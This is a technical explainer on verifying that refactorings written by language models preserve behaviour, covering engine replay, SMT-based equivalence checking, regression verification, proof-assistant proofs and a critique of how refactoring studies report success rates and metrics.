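RefactoringMirror was tested on the 22 solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini that readers in the study had judged buggy. These contained 35 refactorings, including some that nobody had requested. ReExtractor detected 33 of them, and IntelliJ reapplied 32 of those. The other detected refactoring replaced an `if` with a one-line conditional expression, for which IntelliJ had no refactoring command. Replay therefore succeeded for 91.4% of the refactorings (32 of 35). The 94.3% that the paper reports as the success rate is the detection rate (33 of 35).

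Three experts checked the results and found no changed behaviour or compilation errors, but 22 cases without a bug are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 13%. The researchers also didn't try the tool on the other 291 solutions, so their test doesn't show how often replay loses a good change, or whether IntelliJ sometimes breaks code that the model had handled correctly.

Replay only works for edits that match a command in the engine. It can't reproduce the model's version of `total`, because replacing `if rate is None` with `or` isn't a standard refactoring. The function would stay as it was, which is safe but leaves it no tidier. Replay also can't introduce a new algorithm or a different data structure. Nor does it check whether a refactoring improves the code, so if a model renames a clear method to `m`, the engine will make the same change.

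Liu and colleagues suggest showing the user both the replayed code and the model's version. Comparing the two is a good way to find extra edits, even when a programmer does the replay by hand. In the JGit example, both versions would inline the variable, so the rewritten `null` check would stand out.

### Bugs in refactoring engines

Replay relies on the engine being safer than the model. Engines check preconditions, usually once before the user enters details such as a new name and again before making the edit. But according to Gheyi and colleagues, most engines check only some of the necessary conditions, because defining all of them formally is hard.

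One of their examples resembles the Eclipse bug that SafeRefactor exposed, except that the method moves down into a subclass instead of up into a parent class. Eclipse leaves the call `super.k()` unchanged, but in the subclass that call refers to a different version of `k`, so the result changes from 10 to 20.

SafeRefactor's developers found such bugs by generating tiny programs. Gligoric and others instead applied refactorings to five large Java projects and found 77 bugs in Eclipse, according to Gheyi and colleagues.

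Wang and colleagues tested the refactoring engines in Eclipse and IntelliJ, starting from 245 old bug reports for Eclipse and 213 for IntelliJ. From these they extracted 167 programs that compiled, and asked a language model to write variants with features that often cause trouble. They then ran the same refactoring on each variant, looked for inconsistent results and checked these by hand. They found 18 new bugs in the latest versions of the two engines. The developers had confirmed seven and fixed three by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

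One of these bugs appeared in a case that an earlier fix had missed. Eclipse's developers had repaired a command that produced broken code when it moved a method out of an inner class. When the language model put the method inside an anonymous class, which is a class without a name, Eclipse again produced code that didn't compile.

Engines also refuse some safe edits. An old version of Eclipse warned that a duplicated method couldn't reach another method it called if it was moved into a parent class, even though the parent class already declared the called method. During replay, such a warning would be a false alarm.

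None of these studies measures how often an engine fails in everyday use, because the researchers were looking for bugs and often chose awkward programs. One clear advantage of an engine over a model is that the same command on the same code normally gives the same result. Fixing a reported bug also helps everyone who uses that command. Replayed code still needs compiling and testing.

### Asking a solver for an input

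A proof of equivalence doesn't depend on which tool wrote the new code. One way to get such a proof is to use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. If no such values exist, the solver can often prove it.

To compare two functions, the reviewer asks the solver for a permitted input on which their results differ. For `total`, let p be the price and r the rate:

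- old(p, r) = 1.2p if r is missing, and p(1 + r) otherwise
- new(p, r) = 1.2p if r is missing or zero, and p(1 + r) otherwise

The solver then has to find p and r such that

1 ≤ p ≤ 10,000, and r is missing or 0 ≤ r ≤ 1, and old(p, r) ≠ new(p, r)

If r is missing, both sides of the last condition are 1.2p. If r is above zero, both are p(1 + r). The only remaining case is r = 0, and the condition then becomes p ≠ 1.2p, which is true for every permitted price, so the solver might return p = 1 and r = 0. A fuzzer that draws random decimals would almost never try zero, but the solver finds it easily because "r is zero" is one of the conditions in the formula.

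Now suppose the shop's rules guarantee a rate above zero, so the permitted range is 0 < r ≤ 1. No values then satisfy all the conditions. When the solver establishes this, it has proved that the two formulas agree for every permitted price and rate, which no number of tests could do.

This proof holds for the formulas in ordinary algebra, which Python's arithmetic doesn't match exactly. For instance, p(1 + r) and p + pr are equal in algebra, but Python may round them differently. A solver can also account for the computer's rounding rules, but this is usually much slower.

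Nobody has to write the formulas by hand. CrossHair, a tool for Python, calls functions with symbols instead of actual numbers and uses a solver to explore the paths through the code. Its `diffbehavior` command, which CrossHair's *The Details* documents, looks for differences between two functions:

```
crosshair diffbehavior shop.old_total shop.new_total
```

The command has options for how to compare exceptions and how long to search. The time limit matters because no program can decide equivalence for every pair of functions. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) describes a method that gives CrossHair 15 seconds per condition and treats two programs as equivalent if it finds no difference in that time. This is adequate for grouping a model's answers, but a reviewer should record such a result as "no difference found in 15 seconds".

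### Loops, memory and library calls

`total` is easy to turn into a formula because it has no loops. If a function loops over a list, longer lists need longer formulas. A bounded check sets a limit, say ten items, and writes out the loop body ten times. If the solver finds no difference, the two versions agree on lists of up to ten items. But if the code sends emails in batches of 100, a refactoring that loses the last email of every full batch would still pass, because ten items never fill a batch.

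The checker's formula must describe the contents of memory before and after the call, as well as the return value. Otherwise the checker would miss a change from `items = sorted(items)` to `items.sort()`, which reorders the caller's list. The checker must also allow for two variables that refer to the same list.

Library code is often too large to include or isn't available, so the checker needs assumptions about what it does. In the JGit example, the result depends on what the checker assumes about `findRef`. If the checker allows `findRef` to return `null`, a solver can easily find the bug. If it assumes that `findRef` always finds a branch, the solver will "prove" that the faulty refactoring is safe.

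Permitted inputs also need an exact definition, and mistakes in it can be hard to notice. If somebody types `rate > 1 and rate < 0`, no rate qualifies, so the solver correctly reports that the versions do not differ on any permitted input. Checking first that the solver can find at least one permitted input would catch this mistake.

### Regression verification

Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman developed many of the ideas for comparing two versions of a program under the name regression verification. *Verifying Procedural Programs via Constrained Rewriting Induction* (2014) credits them with a 2008 proof rule for functions that call themselves. This function, which adds up a list of whole numbers, shows the idea:

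```python
def add_up(items):
    if not items:
        return 0
    return items[0] + add_up(items[1:])
```

If a refactoring swaps the two sides of the plus sign, we can prove by induction that the result stays the same. Both versions return 0 for an empty list. For a longer list, we assume that both versions return the same answer, s, for the shorter list `items[1:]`. The old version then returns `items[0] + s` and the new one returns `s + items[0]`, which are equal. The two versions therefore agree on lists of any length, whereas a bounded check only covers cases up to a limit. The same method works for loops, since a loop can be rewritten as a function that calls itself.

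Godlin and Strichman's later tool goes through a program function by function. Once it has proved that two versions of a function are equivalent, it can replace calls to either with calls to the same unknown function. The only constraint on this function is that equal inputs give equal outputs. The inputs must include anything in memory that affects the result. Otherwise, the solver would treat two calls to `next_id()` as returning the same ID.

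The rule works best when both versions break the problem down in the same way. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) addresses cases where they don't, such as when one version takes one item from the list at a time and the other takes two.

*Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to this approach for C programs. The model proposes a contract stating what the old function requires and guarantees. A verifier checks the contract against the old code and returns any counterexample to the model. Once accepted, the contract replaces the old function in the comparison with the new one. An incorrect contract can't cause a false proof, because the verifier rejects any contract that the old function doesn't satisfy.

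A contract need not cover everything a function does. In one example, a function shrinks a box, and a new version corrects the height. The caller uses only the width, so the contract mentions only the width and the check passes. Leaving out the height makes sense for a bug fix, but a contract for a refactoring should cover everything callers can observe.

The researchers tried their checker on 272 pairs of C programs from a benchmark with many difficult features, such as loops and floating-point arithmetic. Without contracts, it gave a conclusive result for only 70 pairs, although each query was allowed up to five minutes and 104 GB of memory. It never reported a non-equivalent pair as equivalent, but it reported differences in 14 pairs that the benchmark labels equivalent, though some of those labels are wrong.

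Contracts written by Claude Opus 4.8 led to verdicts on another 35 pairs, but 26 of these were false alarms according to the benchmark. A contract often allows results that the old function never produces, so the checker can find differences that don't exist. The method also requires both versions to have the same signature. It considers only runs that finish, so a refactoring that causes an endless loop could pass.

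### Proofs that a computer checks

Some proofs need an idea that a solver won't find by itself. A person or a language model can write such a proof in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Coq. A small program called the kernel then checks every step and rejects a proof with a mistake, so the author doesn't have to be reliable.

In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) made small refactorings to Lean functions and tried to prove each one automatically with a fixed list of standard proof steps.

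| Refactoring | Attempted | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Store the result in a variable before returning it | 181 | 180 |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 179 | 178 |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18 | 18 |
| Invert a condition and swap its branches | 32 | 32 |
| Swap the two sides of an operation such as `+` | 122 | 50 |

When the refactoring swapped the sides of a plus sign, nearly all the failed proofs were for functions that call themselves, like `add_up`. Proving equivalence for those functions usually takes induction, which wasn't on the list, so a failed proof doesn't mean that behaviour changed. A team that rejected every refactoring without a proof would have rejected 59% of these swaps.

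Mandiga and Li also looked at functions that already had a proof of correctness. After a refactoring that moved code into a helper function, the proofs supplied with the benchmark still worked only 4.3% of the time on average, even though behaviour was unchanged. Changing a single name fixed 51 of the 54 broken proofs on which they tried it.

Language models can now write much harder equivalence proofs. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) gave 189 short Lean functions to an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent had to write a faster version of each function and prove that both versions give the same result on every valid input. It succeeded for 156 of them. For the other 33, it may have failed to find a faster version or to complete the proof, so these failures don't necessarily mean that it changed the function's behaviour.

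One of the functions finds the length of the longest increasing sequence in a list, where the sequence may skip items. The original tries including and excluding each item, so the work can double with every item added. The agent's version fills in a table instead and ran over 4,000 times faster. The two versions have almost nothing in common, so no refactoring engine could replay the change, and the agent had to prove that each table lookup gives the same answer as the corresponding call in the original.

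The researchers also tried this on whole applications. Few exist in Lean, so agents first translated programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. In 17 of the translated applications, the agent then produced 92 faster functions with proofs. It chose only functions that don't read files, use the network or do other input or output.

These proofs compare one Lean function with another and don't cover the translation into Lean. Across 40 translated programs, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the tests that the originals passed, so some behaved differently. The optimised applications also ran at about 15% of the originals' speed, which makes them poor replacements.

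A reviewer who receives such a proof can rely on the kernel to check the steps but should read the statement being proved. That statement must refer to the real old and new functions and cover all permitted inputs. Lean also lets an author skip part of a proof by writing `sorry`, or add an unproved assumption as an axiom. Mandiga and Li therefore had Lean list the axioms behind each of their 458 proofs. Ye and colleagues checked the agent's proofs in a fresh copy of the project so that the agent couldn't alter the original function.

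The most practical example so far for code in a mainstream programming language doesn't use a language model. Britton, Pak and Potanin (2026), in *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust*, built a tool that moves part of a Rust function into a new one. It can then translate the original and refactored code into Coq and generate a proof that they are equivalent. It proved equivalence in 19 of 20 test cases, with pieces of code 3 to 44 lines long. Each proof took about two to four seconds, not counting an initial translation of up to 15 seconds.

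The researchers then introduced a small change in behaviour into each of the 19, and Coq rejected every one. The twentieth case had failed although the refactoring was correct. It contained a loop that clearly ends after a set number of attempts, but Coq couldn't verify this in the translated code.

The researchers also chose test cases that avoid parts of Rust the translator doesn't support, including some common macros and automatically generated equality checks. A reviewer working with ordinary Rust code would therefore probably get a proof less often than 19 times out of 20.

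## How success rates and other counts mislead

A success rate depends on what counts as a success and which candidates the researchers leave out, so two correct rates from the same study can give very different impressions of how safe a model's refactorings are. Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues provide several examples, because they measured GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 in many ways. The same problems can affect results for newer models.

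### 100% in the textbook, 41% in a project

The researchers used two sets of code. The first contained a short textbook example for each of the 61 refactorings in Fowler's catalogue, and two people judged the results by reading them. The second contained 53 real refactorings of 11 types from ANTLR4 and JUnit. For these, scripts compiled the results and ran the projects' tests.

Four of the five prompts named the refactoring. Of these, one also gave two worked examples, one gave Fowler's step-by-step instructions, and one gave a formal rule from a tool that detects refactorings. The fifth prompt only asked for better code with the same behaviour.

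| Model | Prompt | Textbook examples passed by readers | Real candidates that compiled | Average new test failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Name only | 90.2% | 38.6% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Two examples | Not tried | 41.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Steps | 100% | 41.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rule | 100% | 38.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General goal | 36.1% | 46.5% | 0.060 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Name only | 54.1% | 51.1% | 0.807 |
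| GPT-4o-mini | Two examples | Not tried | 39.0% | 0.176 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Steps | 83.6% | 44.3% | 0.171 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rule | 67.4% | 41.5% | 0.190 |
| GPT-4o-mini | General goal | 29.5% | 44.3% | 0.004 |

With step-by-step instructions, DeepSeek passed every textbook example, yet only 41% of its candidates for real projects compiled, and none of those caused a new test failure. The two results measure different things on different code. For the textbook examples, readers checked whether the model had carried out the refactoring in the book. Some of these examples couldn't have been compiled. One renames a function from `circum` to `circumference` but includes neither its parameters nor its body. In a real project, the new code also has to fit the variables, methods and imports around it.

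The tests showed no new failures, but they ran only on the 41% of refactorings that compiled. Some of the other 59% may have failed to compile because of the researchers' scripts, as the broken strings in ANTLR4 suggest.

The paper's results for each type of refactoring don't show this distinction. The paper lists 0 new test failures for DeepSeek's attempts to inline a variable, none of which compiled, and also 0 for its attempts to split a variable, all of which compiled. A dash would be clearer for inlining, because none of that code was tested.

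### One mistake behind an average

GPT-4o-mini caused the most new test failures, on average, when it replaced nested conditions with guard clauses, which are early exits from a function. These refactorings averaged 3.388 new failures, with a standard deviation of 8.861. Every other type of refactoring averaged 0.026 or less.

A standard deviation more than twice the average suggests that a few candidates broke many tests while most broke none. In fact, the published figures exactly fit the following breakdown of 85 candidates (17 combinations of case and prompt, with five runs each):

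| Result | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Didn't compile | 42 |
| Compiled and caused 36 new test failures | 8 |
| Compiled and caused none | 35 |

If eight of the 85 candidates fail 36 tests each and the rest fail none, the average is 8 × 36 / 85 = 3.388 failed tests per candidate. This reconstruction also gives the right standard deviation if the five runs of each combination are averaged first. The eight faulty candidates probably all contain the same mistake in the same piece of code, since each fails the same number of tests.

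"About three new failures per refactoring" is therefore a poor description of what happened. A more useful description is that 8 of the 43 candidates that compiled (19%) failed tests, probably all in one case. The number of failed tests is a weak measure of how serious a mistake is, because it depends on how many tests use the code.

The reconstruction works only if the 42 candidates that didn't compile are counted as having no test failures. Without them, the average would be 6.7. Counting them this way means a model can lower its average by writing more code that doesn't compile.

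The same mistake accounts for nearly all of the 0.807 average for GPT-4o-mini's name-only prompt. Without that one case, the average would be below 0.01. The average is a number of tests per candidate, but it is easy to misread as 80.7% of candidates failing.

DeepSeek averaged 0.033 new failures when introducing guard clauses, but only 31% of its attempts compiled, compared with 51% for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek's code may have failed to compile on the case that GPT-4o-mini got wrong. A fairer comparison would use only cases where both models' code compiled, and report the compilation rates separately.

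### Small edits pass easily

Like unchanged code, very small edits tend to compile and pass the tests. DeepSeek's attempts to extract a variable compiled 94% of the time and caused no new failures, but only 16% of its attempts to move statements within a method compiled.

DeepSeek's results with the general goal show how far success and preservation can diverge. Readers passed only 36.1% of its textbook examples, because it often did something other than the refactoring in the book. On real code, however, this prompt gave DeepSeek its highest compilation rate and an average of 0.06 new failures. Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues suggest that some of these edits were minimal, such as renaming a variable.

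The length of the code supports this explanation for DeepSeek. The original methods averaged 23.7 lines, and DeepSeek's versions averaged 28 with the general goal and about 32 with the other prompts. But GPT-4o-mini wrote its longest code with the general goal, 31.4 lines, and still caused almost no new failures. It may have avoided risky changes because the prompt left open what to edit. The general goal also wasn't DeepSeek's safest prompt, since the other four caused no new failures.

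Studies should report how many candidates the model returned unchanged and how large the other edits were. They should also report results separately for each type of refactoring, since a study with mostly variable extractions will report a much higher success rate than one with mostly moved statements.

The choice of projects affects the success rate just as much. In four of the five runs, DeepSeek's code compiled in 73 of 179 attempts on ANTLR4 (41%) and 25 of 30 on JUnit (83%). The combined rate is 47%, but it would be about 62% if both projects had the same number of attempts.

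### The same results divided by different totals

GPT-4o-mini's textbook results can produce three very different success rates:

- It succeeded in 58% of its 229 attempts.
- It succeeded with every prompt for 14 of the 61 refactorings (23%).
- It succeeded with at least one prompt for 52 of the 61 (85%).

The 85% figure is relevant to someone who will try several prompts and can recognise a good result, but the 23% figure is a better guide for someone who needs the model to work whatever the prompt.

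Excluding candidates also changes a rate. Dristi and Dwyer, who compared old and new programs on fuzzed inputs, started with 4,368 refactorings. They excluded 830 that timed out or didn't compile, and found changed behaviour in 933 of the remaining 3,538.

| What somebody wants to know | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the candidates that compile and finish in time change behaviour? | 933 / 3,538 | 26.4% |
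| How many of all candidates fail in any of these ways? | (933 + 830) / 4,368 | 40.4% |
| How many of all candidates did the fuzzer show to change behaviour? | 933 / 4,368 | 21.4% |

The 26.4% figure is the right one for a reviewer who has already compiled the code and run it within a time limit, and wants to know what else could be wrong. The 40.4% figure is more useful for deciding whether to use the model at all, because a refactoring that doesn't compile is useless to the programmer who asked for it.

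However, in the 40.4%, every timeout counts as the model's fault. A timeout can mean the refactoring introduced an endless loop, but the original program may also have been too slow for thousands of inputs. Running the original with the same time limit would help separate these cases. The 21.4% is the least useful of the three, because excluded candidates count towards its total but not as failures.

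The paper's figures for individual benchmarks may be unreliable. With six models and two prompts, the 100 programs from APPS can yield at most 1,200 refactorings, but the paper lists 1,265 as analysed. The counts for the three benchmarks add up to the correct total, so some refactorings may be listed under the wrong benchmark, in which case the overall figure of 26.4% would still be right.

Leaving out requests that produced no answer can also make a model look better. *Exploring the potential of general purpose LLMs* (2025), the journal version of Liu and colleagues' study, gives the numbers of buggy solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini:

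| | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 180 | 180 |
| Solutions proposed | 176 | 137 |
| Buggy solutions | 13 | 9 |
| Buggy share of solutions | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Buggy share of requests | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Requests that led to a solution with no known bug | 90.6% | 71.1% |

Gemini proposed nothing for 43 requests, so someone who needed all 180 refactorings would have got far more usable code from GPT-4. Yet Gemini looks slightly safer than GPT-4 if we divide the bugs by the number of solutions, and safer still if we divide them by the number of requests.

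### What 50 studies mean by accuracy

Martinez, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that "accuracy" has no common meaning in this field. They found that 22 of the studies (44%) report performance metrics such as accuracy, precision or recall, and another 19 report quality metrics such as the number of lines. We can't tell from the 44% how many studies measured whether behaviour was preserved, because precision and recall often describe how well a tool finds code that needs refactoring.

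These are some of the accuracy figures in the review, with what each one appears to count:

| "Accuracy" | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Correct changes to `switch` statements in one project |
| 98.75% | Matches between a model's names and those people chose |
| 96.8% | Refactorings that ChatGPT judged to preserve behaviour |
| 86.67% | Successful rewrites of C and C++ code for hardware design |
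| 78.61% | Correct interpretations of what a code reviewer wanted |
| 58.78% | Problems removed from test code |

Averaging these figures or ranking the models by them would make no sense. The 100% may not describe a language model, because it comes from a study by Gehring that also tested a rule-based tool, and according to the review, ChatGPT's best result there was 16 correct out of 20. The review's conclusion that accuracy was "consistently high (above 87.8%)" also contradicts its table, which lists four lower figures.

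A study of Java loops by Midolo and colleagues, which the review also covers, shows how much a success rate can depend on what is counted as success. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote 2,101 of 2,132 loops in another style, a success rate of 98.5%, but only 28.8% of the rewritten loops compiled.

A paper can also keep a percentage after the counts behind it have changed. The review reports in one place that 72% of studies mention no precautions against testing a model on its training data, and in another that 59.61% mention none. Its table lists 31 studies that mention none and five that are unclear. Counting the unclear ones as mentioning none gives 36 of 50, or 72%. The 59.61% matches 31 out of 52, so it may come from a draft that covered two more studies.

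### How the studies checked preservation

For each study, the review also lists how the researchers checked that behaviour was unchanged. "Manual analysis" means people examined the code, "static analysis" means a tool examined it without running it, and "dynamic analysis" means somebody ran it.

| Checks listed | Studies |
|---|---|
| Manual analysis only | 21 |
| Static analysis only | 8 |
| Manual and static analysis | 12 |
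| Dynamic analysis, alone or with others | 8 |
| Not applicable | 1 |

This makes it look as if only 8 of the 50 studies ran any code, but at least 10 did. Two that the review lists under manual analysis also ran tests. Shirafuji and colleagues checked Python programs against hidden test cases, and Choi and colleagues used both handwritten and generated tests. The review mentions these tests in a separate table about methods. The other labels may need checking too.

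The review also classifies the study by DePalma and colleagues as static analysis, although its figure of 97.2% for behaviour preservation came from asking ChatGPT about its own refactorings. Martinez and colleagues list the study's "accuracy" as 96.8%, in a column headed "Correctness". They cite this figure in separate discussions of renaming, code formatting and loop optimisation, and as evidence that models can rename reliably.

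The small difference between 97.2% and 96.8% is unexplained, although AlOmar co-wrote both papers. More importantly, the figure covers all of the study's refactorings together, so it can't show how often renaming is safe. Anyone who reads only the review could easily mistake ChatGPT's opinion of its own work for a measured success rate at renaming.

Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues avoided this by having each model judge the other's textbook refactorings and comparing the verdicts with those of the human readers. In one direction, the model's verdicts matched the readers' 77.7% of the time. A judge that always answered "success" would have matched them 80% of the time, since the readers passed 80% of these refactorings. The paper may have swapped the two models here, because it attributes the 80% to GPT-4o-mini's refactorings, whereas in the main results the readers passed 58% of GPT-4o-mini's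 and 80% of DeepSeek's.

A refactored program can be counted as executing correctly even if its output has changed. *RefactorGPT* (Karabiyik, 2025) describes a system of four agents that refactors code and repairs errors. Its abstract reports "full execution correctness" on 54 short Python and Java examples, meaning that every final program ran without an error. In 6 of the 54 cases (11%), the output still differed from the original program's.

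The published paper does at least include that comparison. According to PeerJ's *Review History* (2025), a reviewer of the first version had objected that "Behavior preservation is not evaluated".

### Similarity to a developer's code

Some studies compare a model's refactoring with one a developer wrote. CodeBLEU, a common measure for this, combines the overlap in words and symbols with similarities in the code's structure and in how data moves between variables. A score of 1 means the two refactorings match on all of these.

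Similar code can behave differently. If a refactoring of `total` changes `1 + rate` to `1 - rate`, nearly all the code still matches the original, but the function now subtracts tax instead of adding it. Equivalent code can also look very different, for example when one version uses a loop and the other a formula.

GPT-4o-mini's results on real projects show how little the score has to do with whether code even compiles:

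| Refactoring | Average CodeBLEU | Compiled |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce an assertion | 0.667 | 20% |
| Introduce a special case | 0.658 | 0% |
| Extract a function | 0.596 | 61% |
| Inline a variable | 0.496 | 0% |
| Extract a variable | 0.442 | 91% |

Variable extractions have the lowest score, but they compiled most often of these five refactorings and caused no new test failures. One likely reason for the low score is that there are many good ways to extract a variable. A developer might store `file.getPath()` in a variable called `path`, while a model chooses `filePath` or extracts a different expression. The methods were also short, so a few different words can lower the score considerably.

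CodeBLEU can still be useful for finding out how closely a model imitates a particular developer.

### Smells, complexity and length

The number of code smells removed doesn't show whether a refactoring preserved behaviour, because deleting a method also removes all its smells. Martinez and colleagues cite a Java study by Cordeiro, Noei and Zou in which the best prompt removed 43% of smells, but only 34.5% of the results passed their unit tests, which is the more serious finding.

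Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code, has the same weakness. The original `total` has a complexity of 2, because its `if` creates two paths. The model's version has a complexity of 1 in tools that don't count `or` as a branch. The score improves because the model removed the explicit test for a missing rate, but that change also makes the shop overcharge for tax-exempt goods.

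Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues suggest that giving models only a general goal can improve code quality, based partly on a fall in complexity. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini's code had an average complexity of 5.825, compared with 6.081 for the original methods. They say this slightly outperforms the developers' own refactorings, but the developers' average was marginally better, at 5.820. DeepSeek's average was 6.052, close to the original, and it did better when the prompt gave only the refactoring's name. All these differences are small compared with the variation between individual methods, with standard deviations above 5. The averages also seem to include code that never compiled, because the paper lists complexity scores for refactoring types where none of the code compiled.

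Some researchers count both an increase and a decrease in the same measure as an improvement. Karabiyik writes that fewer lines often suggest cleaner code, but later treats an increase in lines and functions as a sign of more maintainable code. Researchers should decide in advance which result would count as worse.

Karabiyik's measurements for Python also look wrong. The original programs average 1.11 lines, even the hard ones, and the final versions average 40.7. But the originals have an average complexity of 4.22, which would be strange for programs of about one line. Perhaps the dataset stored each program as a single line of text, in which case most of the apparent growth would come from how the script counted lines.

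### An account of every candidate

Most of these problems would be easy to spot if studies gave every request exactly one final outcome. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Final outcome | Requests | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| No code returned | 6 | Whether the model refused or the reply was empty |
| Code returned unchanged | 10 | Whether the prompt allowed this |
| Lost by the researchers' scripts | 4 | Whether the original code survives the same scripts |
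| Didn't parse or compile | 30 | The first error message |
| Not tested | 45 | Whether no test reached the change (40) or the run timed out (5) |
| Behaviour changed | 15 | An input that shows the difference |
| No difference found, but the requested refactoring is missing | 20 | What the model did instead |
| No difference found, and the requested refactoring is present | 70 | The tests and inputs used, and how much of the changed code they ran |
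| **Total** | **200** | |

A study with these results could truthfully report that 86% of tested candidates showed no change in behaviour (90 of 105), or that 35% of requests led to the right refactoring with no difference found (70 of 200). Readers who have the whole table can calculate whichever rate they need.

The "not tested" row also makes the failure rate uncertain. Of the 150 candidates that changed the code and compiled, 15 are known to change behaviour and 45 are untested. The share that changes behaviour could be anywhere from 10%, if all the untested candidates are harmless, to 40%, if they are all faulty. Writing tests for a random sample of the 45 would narrow that range.
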